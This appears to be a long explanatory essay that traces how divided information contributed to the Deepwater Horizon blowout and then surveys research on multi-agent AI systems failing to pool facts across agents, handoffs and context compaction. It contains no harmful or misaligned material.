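The National Oil Spill Commission found that Transocean had not told the Deepwater Horizon's crew about the lessons of this near miss. Of the four pieces of missing information, this one might have helped the most, because the crew could have acted on it without anyone else's permission. In the last hour before the explosion, while they were replacing mud with seawater, they missed several signs that oil and gas had entered the well. They might have watched more carefully if they had known that a well could leak after passing the test. But a crew can read a warning about another rig and still think it doesn't apply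 to them, especially if they receive many such warnings.

### Four plans in nine days

Before leaving, the crew had to put a cement plug near the top of the well as a second barrier. BP kept changing how and when they would do this.

| Date in April | Depth of plug below the seabed | Liquid around the plug | When to run the negative pressure test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 933 feet | Seawater | No test in the plan |
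| 14 | 3,300 feet | Mud | After setting the plug |
| 15–16 | 3,300 feet | Seawater | Before setting the plug |
| 20 | 3,300 feet | Seawater | Partway through replacing the mud |

The deeper plug made room to install a piece of equipment called a lockdown sleeve, but setting it in seawater meant removing much more mud first. The pressure lost, in pounds per square inch (psi), is roughly:

0.052 × (weight of mud − weight of seawater) × depth

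Seawater weighs 8.6 pounds per gallon, and one of BP's emails gave the mud's weight as 14 pounds per gallon. The seabed lay 5,067 feet below the sea surface, so the shallow plug would have required replacing mud with seawater down to 6,000 feet below the surface, which would have lowered the pressure at the bottom of the well by about 1,700 psi. The deep plug required seawater down to 8,367 feet, which lowered the pressure by about 2,350 psi. Until the plug was in place, the cement at the bottom would be the only physical barrier.

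The crew first saw the final plan at 11 a.m. on 20 April, about four hours before they began preparing for the test. If they had seen it earlier, they would have had time to ask for another barrier, such as heavier mud kept in the lower part of the well or an added plug farther down. But BP's engineers could not have told the crew how dangerous the plan was, because they had made no formal assessment of its risks. Guide said his team had never discussed the risk of setting the plug so deep.

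The Minerals Management Service had approved the version of 16 April in less than 90 minutes. BP did not tell the agency about the final changes, although BP had asked for approval of a similar change at another well in 2006. Telling the agency might not have made much difference, because its rules did not require a negative pressure test and its staff lacked the training to judge the overall risk. According to ABC13's *Commission releases key findings of BP oil spill investigation*, no regulation set out how to perform the test or what counted as passing it.

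Bartlit's team listed more than ten decisions and conditions that made the cement more likely to fail, including the small number of centralizers, the small volume of cement and the use of foam. They found no sign that any one person at BP had identified all these risks. A representative of another major oil company told them that, given so many risks, his company would not have relied on the cement to stop oil and gas rising outside the casing, even after a successful test. He said this after the disaster, but it suggests that a competent person who knew of all the risks would have been alarmed. Bartlit's team conceded, however, that a full review might not have changed any of BP's design decisions.

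### The reading that everyone saw

The negative pressure test could have made up for most of these gaps, because it could reveal a leak in the cement even to someone who did not know the cause. The crew pumped seawater down the drill pipe and closed a rubber seal around it, so that the mud above the seal would no longer press on the well. They then opened the pipe to let the pressure drop and closed it again. If the cement had been sound, the pressure would have stayed at zero. Instead it rose after each of three attempts, the last time to 1,400 psi, about what experts would have expected with no cement in the well.

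The well site leaders and the crew saw that this needed explaining. According to three BP witnesses, Jason Anderson, a Transocean supervisor, said that heavy mud was pushing down on the rubber seal and raising the pressure below it, which he called a "bladder effect". Transocean disputes their account, and Anderson died in the explosion. Every industry expert Bartlit's team spoke to said no such effect exists. Even if it did, releasing the pressure should have eliminated it.

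Don Vidrine, one of the well site leaders, asked for a second test through the kill line, another pipe connected to the same well. For 30 minutes the pressure in the kill line stayed at zero while the drill pipe still showed 1,400 psi. The two readings should have matched, but the group accepted the zero and declared the test a success.

The kill line may have been blocked. To separate the mud from the seawater, BP had used leftover material made for plugging cracks in rock. It did so because the material, once used in the well, could be dumped at sea instead of disposed of onshore as hazardous waste. The supplier had warned that the material could clog narrow openings. The commission criticized BP for using it without a proper safety review, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2013).

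Everyone in the group had seen the reading and discussed it at length, so divided knowledge doesn't explain why they dismissed it. Vidrine later said he had talked about the 1,400 psi for so long that the crew found it "humorous". The other well site leader, Bob Kaluza, reasoned that if Anderson had seen the effect so many times, it must be real. The group seems to have looked for reasons to keep the view they already held, as people did in the experiments where they chose a candidate too early.

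Suppose they had first put the chance that the cement had failed at 1 in 100, and had thought a pressure reading of 1,400 psi was 20 times as likely with failed cement as with sound cement. By Bayes' rule, they should have put the chance of failure at about 17 percent after the reading. If they had known about the laboratory tests and the centralizers, they might have started at 1 in 5, and the same reading would have raised the chance to about 83 percent.

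But a 17 percent chance of a leak was far too high to continue. Someone who understood the test would also have considered the reading much stronger evidence. If the reading were 10,000 times as likely with failed cement as with sound cement, even the group that started at 1 in 100 should have been 99 percent sure of a leak. The missing facts therefore mattered mainly because the group misunderstood the reading.

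An outsider might have corrected them, but there is no evidence that anyone on the rig asked the engineers onshore for advice before accepting the result. Shortly before 9 p.m., about an hour after the test ended, Vidrine told Mark Hafle, a BP engineer in Houston, that there had been problems with the test. Hafle had live data from the well on his screen at the time, about an hour before the first explosion at 9:49.

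### What the inquiries concluded

The commission blamed "a single overarching failure - a failure of management" at all three companies, as quoted in *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause* (McCoy, 2011). Its counsel's report came closest to blaming compartmentalized information when it said that the companies had "failed to communicate key information to people who could have made a difference".

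The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also set up a committee to study the disaster. One member, David Hofmann, examined who was in charge on the rig. He explains in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Out of sight, out of mind* that Transocean's captain was in command when the rig was moving and BP's representative was in command when it was drilling. In an emergency, it could therefore be unclear who should decide, and sharing more information would not have settled that question.

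The Chemical Safety Board was more concerned with how written policies differed from practice. ISHN's *CSB offshore risk management regulatory oversight still inadequate in Gulf* reports that, according to the board's draft, many of BP's and Transocean's pre-disaster policies would have met the rules introduced afterward. The draft also cited a government audit that found some companies still cared more about documenting compliance than about managing risks. On this view, a company can have a rule for sharing information or reviewing a change and still not follow it.

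Federal judge Carl Barbier ruled in 2014 that BP was grossly negligent and 67 percent responsible for the accident, according to AFP (2014). Transocean was 30 percent responsible and Halliburton 3 percent. These percentages are shares of legal fault, so they don't measure how much each company knew.

Barbier said that BP knew the well was particularly dangerous, which counts against the idea that the structure hid the danger from the company. He also found willful misconduct, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2015) noted in a later ruling. Still, a company can know that a well is dangerous without knowing that its cement has failed. Barbier defined gross negligence as an extreme departure from the care required, or a failure to take even slight care, so a company can be grossly negligent because it failed to ask.

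JPT's *Risk management* summarizes a different explanation, from the sociologist Andrew Hopkins. He argues that BP's people made decisions by consensus, so nobody felt personally responsible for thinking them through. For example, the team that declared the cement a success also decided to skip a cement bond log, a measurement that could have shown whether the cement had channels. Hopkins also thinks the pressure test was not an independent safeguard, because the people who ran it already believed the cement was good. His account explains the pressure test better than divided knowledge does, because it accounts for how a group could see a warning together and still dismiss it.

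But it doesn't explain why the crew had never heard about the centralizers or the North Sea. Consensus can even make such gaps worse, if each person assumes someone else has checked what he can't see.

### Contracts and the fear of liability

BP's contractors had information BP needed, but they depended on BP for work, and some of their staff thought their job was to do what BP asked. A technician from Weatherford, which supplied the centralizers, was so worried about BP's decision not to use the extra ones that he called his supervisor. He was told, "Third party, we do what the company man requests." Gagliano said he would have recommended a bond log because of the small number of centralizers, but he "was never asked".

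Contracts can also give a company little reason to speak up. If a warning would cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, it would save $10 million on average. A contractor that expected to pay 3 percent of the damage, the share of fault the court assigned to Halliburton, would save only $300,000. It might stay silent if the warning would delay the job and annoy a valuable customer. If the customer had also agreed to indemnify the contractor, meaning to cover its losses, the contractor would have even less to gain.

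Fear of liability can also discourage a company from writing down its doubts. When Bartlit revealed in October 2010 that both companies had received bad test results, Congressman Edward Markey said that their knowledge "only solidifies their liability", as Claims Journal (2010) reported. A lawyer who read this might advise a client to put fewer worries in emails. But a company that says nothing can still be liable, and a written warning can help a contractor show that it did its duty.

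There is little direct evidence that fear of lawsuits kept anyone at Macondo quiet before the blowout. Deference to BP, poor reports and carelessness explain most of the silence at least as well. The evidence is much stronger for the period after the blowout, when billions of dollars depended on who was to blame. Halliburton refused to give its cement additives to the laboratory that BP had hired, and later declined to let its staff explain the test results to Bartlit's team in recorded interviews. Both well site leaders declined to speak to investigators, one citing his health and the other his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. Transocean's own investigation blamed BP's decisions, according to OE Digital's *Transocean's Macondo report pins blame on BP*.

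Congress had not given the commission the power to compel testimony, though Bartlit's team said most of the companies and people involved had cooperated. The team recommended a permanent body that would have this power and would try to establish the facts rather than decide legal liability. Such a body could help other crews learn from an accident, but companies might still withhold information if courts could use its findings against them.

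## Experiments with AI agents that each hold part of the facts

Researchers can give AI agents the same problem many times and change only which agent gets which facts, which is impossible with a past event such as the last evening at Macondo, when the crew didn't have Halliburton's test results. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks, and tested 15 language models on it. Agents that discussed divided facts chose the right answer 30.1 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents that had all the facts.

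### Three ways out of a village

In one task, four agents must decide where to evacuate a village after heavy rain. The villagers can go to West City over a bridge, to East Town through a tunnel, or to North Hill by a driveway or on foot.

All four agents know the same seven facts. West City has hotels stocked with supplies, and East Town offers shelter and volunteers. The school at North Hill lacks privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it. These facts make North Hill look like the worst choice. Each agent also has one fact that the others lack.

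| Route | What one agent knows | What another agent knows | What follows from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge to West City | The river is just below the bridge | A dam upstream is about to release water | The bridge will flood |
| Tunnel to East Town | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel | A massive fire is blocking the truck | The tunnel is blocked |

Only North Hill is left, because the mudslide covered the trails but not the driveway. No agent can work this out alone. An agent that knows only the river's height, for example, can reasonably assume that the bridge is still open. The group has distributed knowledge of the answer, much as the pump company had distributed knowledge of its faulty seal.

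In Stasser and Titus's student election, each hidden fact counted for or against a candidate on its own. The evacuation task is harder in one way, because an agent that knows about the truck may not see why it matters until another agent mentions the fire.

The agents post messages that everyone can read, and then each agent votes. The researchers don't tell the agents that their facts differ. They instruct them to keep each message to one or two sentences, which limits how much an agent can disclose at a time.

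### How the researchers chose the tasks

Li and colleagues wrote three tasks themselves, adapted five from experiments on people, and had GPT-4.1 write the others. They instructed it to make the shared facts point to a wrong option and to make every hidden fact necessary for finding the right one. They then tested 200 candidate tasks on GPT-4.1 agents before any discussion. Fifty-seven passed, which required the agents to be right at least 80 percent of the time with all the facts and at most 20 percent of the time with only their own share.

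The filter makes it unlikely that GPT-4.1 failed in groups because the puzzles were too hard. That explanation is harder to rule out for other models, whose scores with all the facts ranged from 43.5 to 98.1 percent. The filter also selects problems in which dividing the facts hurts performance most, so the 30.1 percent figure doesn't predict how often agents will fail in ordinary work.

### What the models scored

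The researchers ran each task ten times per model and counted the share of agents that voted correctly. Before discussion, the models scored between 8.2 and 21.7 percent. Discussion raised Gemini-2.5-Pro's score by 45 points to 67.1 percent, the best result, but did not change GPT-5-Nano's score. Models that reasoned well alone did not reliably do well in groups. GPT-5, on its minimal reasoning setting, scored 75 points lower after discussion than it did when given all the facts.

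All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, report results on the same tasks for two newer models. After discussion, DeepSeek-V4-Flash groups reached 38.4 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro groups 43.1 percent, compared with 90.7 and 95.4 percent when every agent had all the facts. The gap remained for both models, but two models from one company are limited evidence about a whole generation.

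### Where the discussions went wrong

To find the cause, Li and colleagues varied the discussions, mostly using GPT-4.1 and three tasks of their own. GPT-4.1 scored 73.3 percent on those tasks when given all the facts.

Accuracy rose from 10.8 percent after five rounds of discussion to 23.3 percent after 15, then fell to 13.3 percent after 20. The researchers suggest that long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus, but with only three tasks, the drop could be due to chance.

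Asking the agents to cooperate made little difference. Telling them that others might have different information raised accuracy to 36.7 percent, and telling them to share all their information raised it to 46.7 percent. Even then, the groups were much less accurate than a single agent that had all the facts.

Dissent had opposite effects on different models. When the researchers told one of four GPT-4.1 agents to argue against the others, accuracy rose from 23.3 to 49.2 percent. The same change lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy from 88.9 to 30.6 percent. The Gemini groups had already been pooling their facts well, and the appointed critic apparently disrupted this.

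Larger groups mostly did worse, although the decline was uneven.

| Agents in the group | Number of tasks | Accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 51.4% |
| 4 | 58 | 32.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 18.0% |
| 6 | 5 | 28.3% |
| 7 | 5 | 2.3% |

Each group size had its own tasks, and five tasks are too few to separate the effect of size from the difficulty of particular puzzles. The design also puts large groups at a disadvantage, because in the generated tasks every agent has one hidden fact and the group needs all of them. Seven agents therefore have to share seven facts, while three agents have to share only three. If each fact had an 80 percent chance of being communicated, the chance that all of them were would be 51 percent for three agents and 21 percent for seven.

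The measured fall to 2.3 percent is steeper than that. *Silo-Bench* (2026) tested agents in 54 configurations, giving each agent only its own part of the data. There too, performance collapsed as the tasks became more complex and the number of agents grew.

### Forcing the facts into the open

In a test on 18 tasks, the researchers separated sharing facts from reasoning about them by automatically adding everything an agent knew to its first message. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3 to 98.2 percent.

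In another version, an extra agent acted as secretary and summarized the discussion after each round. This raised Gemini's score a lot, to 71.3 percent, but GPT-4.1 reached only 24.1 percent. A secretary can only keep the group from overlooking facts that someone has already mentioned.

Li and colleagues conclude that the agents could reason over the facts but failed to bring them into the discussion. The researchers then tried a short procedure that did not tell the agents their information differed. In two rounds of exchange, each agent gave one or two facts that bore on the decision and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarized the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. GPT-4.1's score rose from 3.7 to 80.0 percent, Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3 to 72.7 percent, and the smaller Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's from 4.3 to 74.3 percent.

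Luck can't explain this result. In the evacuation task, each agent has eight facts and can mention at most four of them in two rounds. If it picked four at random, it would include its hidden fact half the time, and all four agents would do so only one time in 16. Asking for a reason against the favorite probably explains much of the result, since most of the hidden facts count against it.

The starting figure of 3.7 percent is puzzling, however, because GPT-4.1's average over all 65 tasks, calculated from the results by group size, is about 34 percent. The 18 tasks were the three handwritten ones and 15 picked at random. If GPT-4.1 scored 23.3 percent on the handwritten tasks, as it did elsewhere in the study, it must have scored almost nothing on the other 15, because the handwritten tasks alone would bring the average for the 18 to 3.9 percent. The paper doesn't explain the difference.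 The discussions in these runs may have been shorter, or the scoring stricter. Measured from 34 percent, the procedure's gain would be 46 points instead of 76, which is still larger than the gain from any of the prompts.

### Steering the discussion

Babu and colleagues replaced the fixed order of speakers with a program, Consilience, that decides after every message what the group needs next. It works in a loop:

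1. Each agent reports how likely it thinks each option is.
2. The program measures how uncertain and how divided the group is, whether the last message added evidence or repeated what others had said, how long the discussion has become, and whether the group is growing confident too early.
3. A controller proposes one of four actions: challenge the leading option, ask a dissenter to explain, ask for new evidence, or bring in an agent that has said little.
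4. The program tries out all four actions on copies of the discussion and replaces the proposal if it does much worse than the best alternative.
5. The program picks a speaker. Challenges and requests to explain go to the agent that disagrees most with the group, and requests for evidence go to the one that has spoken least.

In the fourth step, the program scores the state of the discussion with a number *J*, which is lower when the group is less divided and has heard more new evidence. If action *a* would lead to a score of *J*(*a*), its regret is:

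*J*(*a*) − the lowest *J* that any of the actions would lead to

The program uses earlier discussions to set a threshold for how much regret the controller's proposals usually have, and it rejects any proposal that exceeds it. Under certain statistical assumptions, a new proposal will stay within the threshold with at least a chosen probability. This guarantee covers only the program's own score for a single step, so it doesn't make the group's final answer more certain to be right.

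The best controller followed simple fixed rules and averaged 83 percent on HiddenBench across 12 models, compared with 26 percent when agents spoke in a fixed order. With this controller, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered every task correctly. For 11 of the 12 models, at least one version of Consilience matched or beat agents that had all the facts but did not discuss them.

Some of this gain may come from the prompts rather than the steering. Consilience's prompts list each agent's private facts under a heading that marks them as visible only to that agent, and include a request to share relevant evidence whatever action the controller has chosen. HiddenBench's agents had to guess which of their facts were new to the others. Babu and colleagues did not report the accuracy of a fixed speaking order with the labeled prompts, so it is unknown how much each change contributed. Removing any one of the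 four actions lowered average accuracy by less than five points, which suggests that no single action was essential.

The method also uses many more model calls than a fixed speaking order, which needs only one for each message that enters the discussion. Trying out four actions with four agents means generating four messages and 16 updated sets of beliefs, which takes at least 20 calls for each message that enters the discussion.

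### When sharing the facts was not enough

Babu and colleagues also generated a set of travel-planning tasks, which show that agents can fail at more than bringing facts out. Several travelers have different likes and dislikes, some stronger than others, and the best trip is the one with the highest total score. Averaged over 12 models, agents that had all the preferences but did not discuss them chose the best trip 36.6 percent of the time. Agents that each had one traveler's preferences and spoke in a fixed order chose it 49.8 percent of the time. Having all the facts did not ensure a good decision, and discussion seems to have helped the agents add them up.

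In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used real contracts, company filings, medical records and software code. For each problem, they looked for a set of facts that together settle the answer, but no longer do if any one is left out. They then compared one model that had the whole set with a team of agents that had one fact each. Dividing the facts lowered the success rate by an average of 22.9 percentage points across eight models. When the agents first had to find their facts in long documents, the rate fell by another 19.9 points.

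The first of those losses is less than half of HiddenBench's gap of about 50 points, possibly because Park and colleagues did not choose problems in which the shared information misleads. The two tests differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Some of the losses came after the agents had shared the facts. Park and colleagues took finished discussions, added correct inferences that agents had drawn by combining facts, and asked a model to decide again without giving it any new facts. Success rose by 15 to 18 points when a Qwen3 model made the decision and by 6 to 8 points when the stronger GPT-5.5 did. Evidently the deciding models had often failed to draw those inferences themselves.

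Irrelevant messages did even more damage. In 44 tax problems, some agents had long documents but none of the necessary facts. When every agent reported at once, the model that made the decision succeeded 21.2 percent of the time. After the researchers deleted the messages from agents with nothing to contribute, it succeeded 68.9 percent of the time. In HiddenBench, having every agent disclose everything worked with about a dozen short facts. If each agent had a 10,000-word document, the same approach could hide the decisive facts, as NASA's paperwork did.

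A coordinating agent could leave facts hidden by asking questions that were too specific. Park and colleagues tested groups of agents on 59 finance problems and found that giving every agent a turn worked better than having a coordinator question them one by one. The advantage was 17.8 points when each agent had one key fact and 31.4 points when one agent had most of them, because the coordinator's question drew out only part of what that agent knew. When the researchers replaced the questions with a plain invitation to contribute, the gap was no longer larger when one agent had most of the facts.

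Message length also mattered. In two sets of legal problems, GPT-5.5 teams succeeded 55.3 percent of the time when each message was limited to 32 tokens (words or parts of words) and 78.6 percent of the time when the limit was 128. Raising the limit to 256 brought no further gain. HiddenBench limits messages to one or two sentences, which may explain some of its agents' silence.

In a single training run, Park and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model with rewards that depended only on the team's final decision. On problems the model had not seen, its score rose from 33.5 to 41.1 percent, and the share of discussions in which every agent spoke rose from 62.5 to 82.5 percent. But the share of key facts mentioned in those discussions did not measurably increase, so agents that speak more don't necessarily disclose more.

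### Messages that cannot carry the answer

An agent can also follow its instructions exactly and still send something useless. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of a customer who orders one of two equally common types of connector. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. If each reports the probability that the two match, both will truthfully say 50 percent, whichever type they saw. Someone who receives both reports learns nothing about whether the right connector arrived, but would know if each agent had reported the type instead.

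A fuller version tested 60 combinations of orders and products. Combining the agents' exact probabilities gave the correct answer for 44 of them, while passing on the specifications gave the correct answer for all 60. Combining probabilities did work when the agents had separate sensor readings about the same machine, a situation much like that of the pump company's four teams.

Chu and Shen then gave one agent a manual with 16 or 64 entries and another agent the code to look up in it, and limited messages to 64 tokens. All 100 answers were right when the agent with the code spoke first, but 74 were right when the agent with the manual had to send entries without knowing the code. Writing the entries more compactly removed the difference, because the whole manual then fitted into the message.

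With 1,024 entries, though, a model made a few mistakes even when it had the complete manual in compact form, answering 22 of 25 questions correctly. It got all 25 right when the researchers let it reason for longer. Chu and Shen used artificial problems and fairly small models, so the exact figures may not apply to larger models.

A group that keeps a shared memory also has to choose which facts to store. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) concludes that neither rarity nor relevance is a safe rule for choosing them, although hidden profiles might seem a reason to store the facts that only one agent has mentioned. The group's decision depends on how the stored facts balance between the options, and a memory of rare facts can favor one option as heavily as a memory of common ones.

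### Comparing the models with people

Li and colleagues gave their three handwritten tasks to 96 people in groups of four, who chatted online for up to 15 minutes and earned money for correct answers.

| | Own facts, before discussion | Own facts, after discussion | All the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed about half of the gap between people's first score and their score with all the facts, but less than a third of that gap for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was worse than people at pooling facts but better at using a complete set. The comparison depends on the model, though. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 88.9 percent after discussion on what appear to be the same three tasks, more than twice the human groups' score.

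Human groups and groups of AI agents also seem to fail for different reasons. Forgetting explained much of the failure in one set of experiments with students, but HiddenBench's agents had their facts in front of them throughout and still left them out. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), an experiment in which a language model facilitated discussions among people, notes that human groups also leave facts out because sharing takes time and effort. An agent doesn't get tired, but one limited to two sentences also has to leave something out.

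The largest difference between the AI agents and people appears once all the facts are shared. Two models scored above 90 percent when agents were forced to disclose their facts, whereas most people who had already chosen a job candidate failed to find the best one even with every fact on paper. One possible reason is that the discussion prompts printed in the HiddenBench paper don't show an agent its earlier vote, so it may have been less likely to defend that vote.

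The tasks also differed in a way that favored the models. HiddenBench's hidden facts mostly rule options out, as a flooded bridge does, and GPT-4.1 had already solved the generated tasks when given all the facts. Choosing a job candidate means weighing strengths against weaknesses, which makes it easier to discount an unwelcome fact. The travel-planning tasks required that kind of weighing, and models given all the facts usually got them wrong.

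## What AI agents lose when they hand work to one another

HiddenBench gave its agents different facts at the start. In systems used for real work, this division arises because agents split a task and each sees only its own part. They learn about the other parts through the messages that accompany each handoff, when one agent passes unfinished work to another.

### How a lead agent divides a task

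Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) explains a common design. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built the system to research questions on the web. A lead agent reads the user's question, makes a plan and writes instructions for several sub-agents. Each sub-agent has its own context window, which is the text a model can take in at once. The sub-agents search the web and send their findings to the lead agent, which either asks for more or writes the answer.

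Information can drop out at four points:

- The lead agent's instruction may omit part of what the user asked for.
- The sub-agent's report omits most of what the sub-agent read.
- The lead agent's summary omits parts of the reports.
- When an agent's history no longer fits in its window, the software cuts off part of it or replaces it with a summary. Engineers call the second method compaction.

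Much of this loss is intentional. Suppose ten sub-agents each read 100,000 tokens and send back 1,000. The lead agent receives 10,000 tokens, or 1 percent of the million they read. If its context window holds 200,000 tokens, it could not have fit the rest.

The instructions a lead agent gives its sub-agents can cause trouble. Anthropic's lead agents at first gave short instructions, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic's engineers now have the lead agent give each sub-agent an objective, a report format, advice on sources and clear limits to its task. But when they described the system, sub-agents could not coordinate with one another, and the lead agent could not redirect them while they worked.

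### A rule that disappears

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example of two pieces of code that each work alone but fail together. Suppose two sub-agents write this code for the pump company's online shop. The company asked for faster price lookups and a way for staff to upload a new price list, and said the shop must never charge a customer an old price.

The first sub-agent speeds up lookups by keeping a temporary copy of each price a customer looks up. It also changes the shop's existing function for updating a price so that it deletes the copy. The ban on old prices now depends on a new rule: any code that changes a price must also delete the copy.

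| Step | What the sender had | What it passed on | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agent instructs the first sub-agent | The whole request | "Make price lookups faster. Never show an old price." | The plan for uploads |
| First sub-agent reports back | The code and the new rule | "Lookups are faster. All tests pass." | The new rule |
| Compaction shortens the lead agent's history | The request and the report | "Faster lookups with correct prices: done." | That the ban also applies to later work |
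| Lead agent instructs the second sub-agent | The shortened history | "Let staff upload a price list." | The ban and the new rule |
| Lead agent reports to the company | Both sub-agents' reports | "Both features are finished and tested." | That nobody tested them together |

The second sub-agent writes uploaded prices directly to the database without updating the copies. If a customer looks up a $100 part and the staff then upload a price of $80, the shop will still charge the next customer $100. Both sub-agents' tests pass, because the first sub-agent's tests change prices only through the old function and the second's check only the database. The software that merges the two changes also finds no conflict, because the changes affect different lines.

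Together, the agents had enough information to identify this fault. One more sentence in the first sub-agent's report could have prevented it, but that sub-agent had no reason to expect that other code would change prices.

### What early systems' records show

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues studied 1,642 records of work by seven multi-agent systems. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three classes: flaws in a system's design, misalignment between its agents, and poor checking of the result. Agents lost the conversation's history in 2.80 percent of the failures and withheld information in 0.85 percent.

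Those figures probably understate how much information the agents lost, because a reader of such a record classifies the failures she can see. In the shop example, she might see an agent that disobeyed the company's request, or tests that missed a fault, and count the failure under one of those headings instead of as lost information. The models were from the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation, so the shares may have changed since.

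The systems in that study also shared a coordinator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Some of the earlier failures, such as losing a shared conversation history, don't occur there because the agents don't share one. New failures also appear that require private information or agents that answer to different people.

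### How rewriting removes doubts

People who retold an economic forecast mostly left out the indications of how reliable it was. Language models also distort texts as they pass them along. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) set up chains in which each model wrote a new version of the previous model's text, to see whether small biases would build up. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) used similar chains, mainly for repeated translation, and found that the information gradually became distorted.

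Models can make a text sound more certain when they paraphrase it. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) measured how certain a text sounded before and after a model rewrote it. As models repeatedly paraphrased medical texts, the share of results that sounded more certain than the original grew. The share that sounded less certain hardly changed, and stayed below 15 percent for four of the five models. The models' errors grew in one direction, toward certainty, unlike the errors of the people who retold forecasts.

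Reducing the randomness in a model's word choice may make this worse, even though earlier studies found that it reduced other kinds of distortion. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, always choosing the likeliest word, rather than picking partly at random, increased the distortion of certainty by 9 to 20 percent. An engineer who chose this setting to keep facts from changing could end up with more overconfident reports. Paraphrasing a medical text is different from reporting on one's own work, though, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

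### What compaction leaves out

An agent that works alone also hands off work, because each compaction passes the task from an agent that has the full history to one that has only the summary.

The pump company's lists of chemicals illustrated a limit of summaries that also applies to compaction. *KVMem* (2026) points out that a user's constraint may look unimportant during compaction and become critical later.

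Real summaries often contain errors that are harder to notice than an omission. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) sorted failed runs by what the summary had done. In 15 runs, it changed the meaning of the task's constraints. In five, it included an instruction to report a result that the task didn't call for. In six others, it carried forward an earlier choice by the agent or presented a partial result as complete. An agent might ask about a missing constraint, but it has little reason to question one that has been misstated.

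The paper's method keeps the user's original instructions in the agent's context after every compaction, so the agent doesn't have to rely on a summary of them. In the shop example, the lead agent would still have seen the ban on old prices, but it would have lacked the rule about deleting copies because it had never received that rule.

An agent can also keep the facts but lose track of where it is in a task. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) stopped agents at the same decision point, gave them either a summary, a cut-off history within the same length limit, or the full history, and sampled 24 possible next actions in each case. Once summarized, recent events had a weaker or distorted effect on what the agent did next. An agent working from such a summary may redo finished work or stop too early.

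*SemaClaw* (2026) argues that compaction errors are especially harmful because they are silent, add up, and can't be undone once the original history is gone. It offers no measurements, but the reworded constraints are consistent with its claim that the errors are silent.

### Two coding agents against one

Researchers can directly test how much dividing a programming task hurts the result, because they can run the combined code. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 tasks. Each agent had to add one feature to its own copy of the same program, and the two could message each other at any time. Pairs that used GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent assigned both features.

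*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap with newer models, using 155 pairs of requests. In "complementary" pairs, the two pieces of code have to fit together, so one agent's function must not return a list if the other's code expects a dictionary. In "contradictory" pairs, both requests require changes to the same code, and the changes clash unless someone reconciles them.

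| Model and type of request | One agent with both requests | Two agents unaware of each other |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, complementary | 86% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, contradictory | 62% | 16% |
| Open-weight models, complementary | 72% | 53% |
| Open-weight models, contradictory | 60% | 19% |

The agents generally passed the tests for their own requests, as in the shop example. Telling an agent that another one existed did not help significantly, and letting the two exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. Their messages were usually about the right subjects, but the agents read them late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it.

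Messages between Khatua's agents reduced conflicts over who edited which lines, but did not raise the success rate. In one case, two agents divided up the lines correctly but never discussed what values their code should use. The researchers also read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination failed. In 42 percent, one agent had clearly said what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In another 32 percent, an agent did not do what it had promised. The remaining 26 percent came from failures to communicate, such as an unanswered question, so missing information explains only a minority of these failures. In the largest group, the agents who ignored what they were told resemble the people who heard every fact about a job candidate and kept their first choice.

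Larger teams did worse. On 46 of the tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. Each extra agent adds a part that has to work, so some decline is unavoidable, as in HiddenBench. But the added parts alone would have lowered success only to about 57 percent with three agents and 47 percent with four, which suggests that coordination got harder.

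A good message can help much more than these agents' own messages did. Xia and colleagues ran an experiment with 12 real functions from Django, a toolkit for building websites. A script changed how a function worked while GPT-5.5 wrote code that relied on the old version. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs. When the researchers gave the model a short description of the change, it avoided the failure in 89 of 108 runs. But they wrote that description from a template after the change was complete, and agents working at the same time would have to describe changes they hadn't finished.

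It is unclear how often agents run into such conflicts outside these tests, since the researchers chose or built tasks in which the parts affect each other. Xia and colleagues also had agents redo 417 pairs of changes that Django's developers had made. Only one of 834 runs produced combined code that failed a test each change had passed alone. Their first count was higher because they had run more tests on the combined code than on the separate changes. The final figure may be too low, since Django's developers had already reviewed these changes and may have removed the conflicts.

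### The dispute over one agent or many

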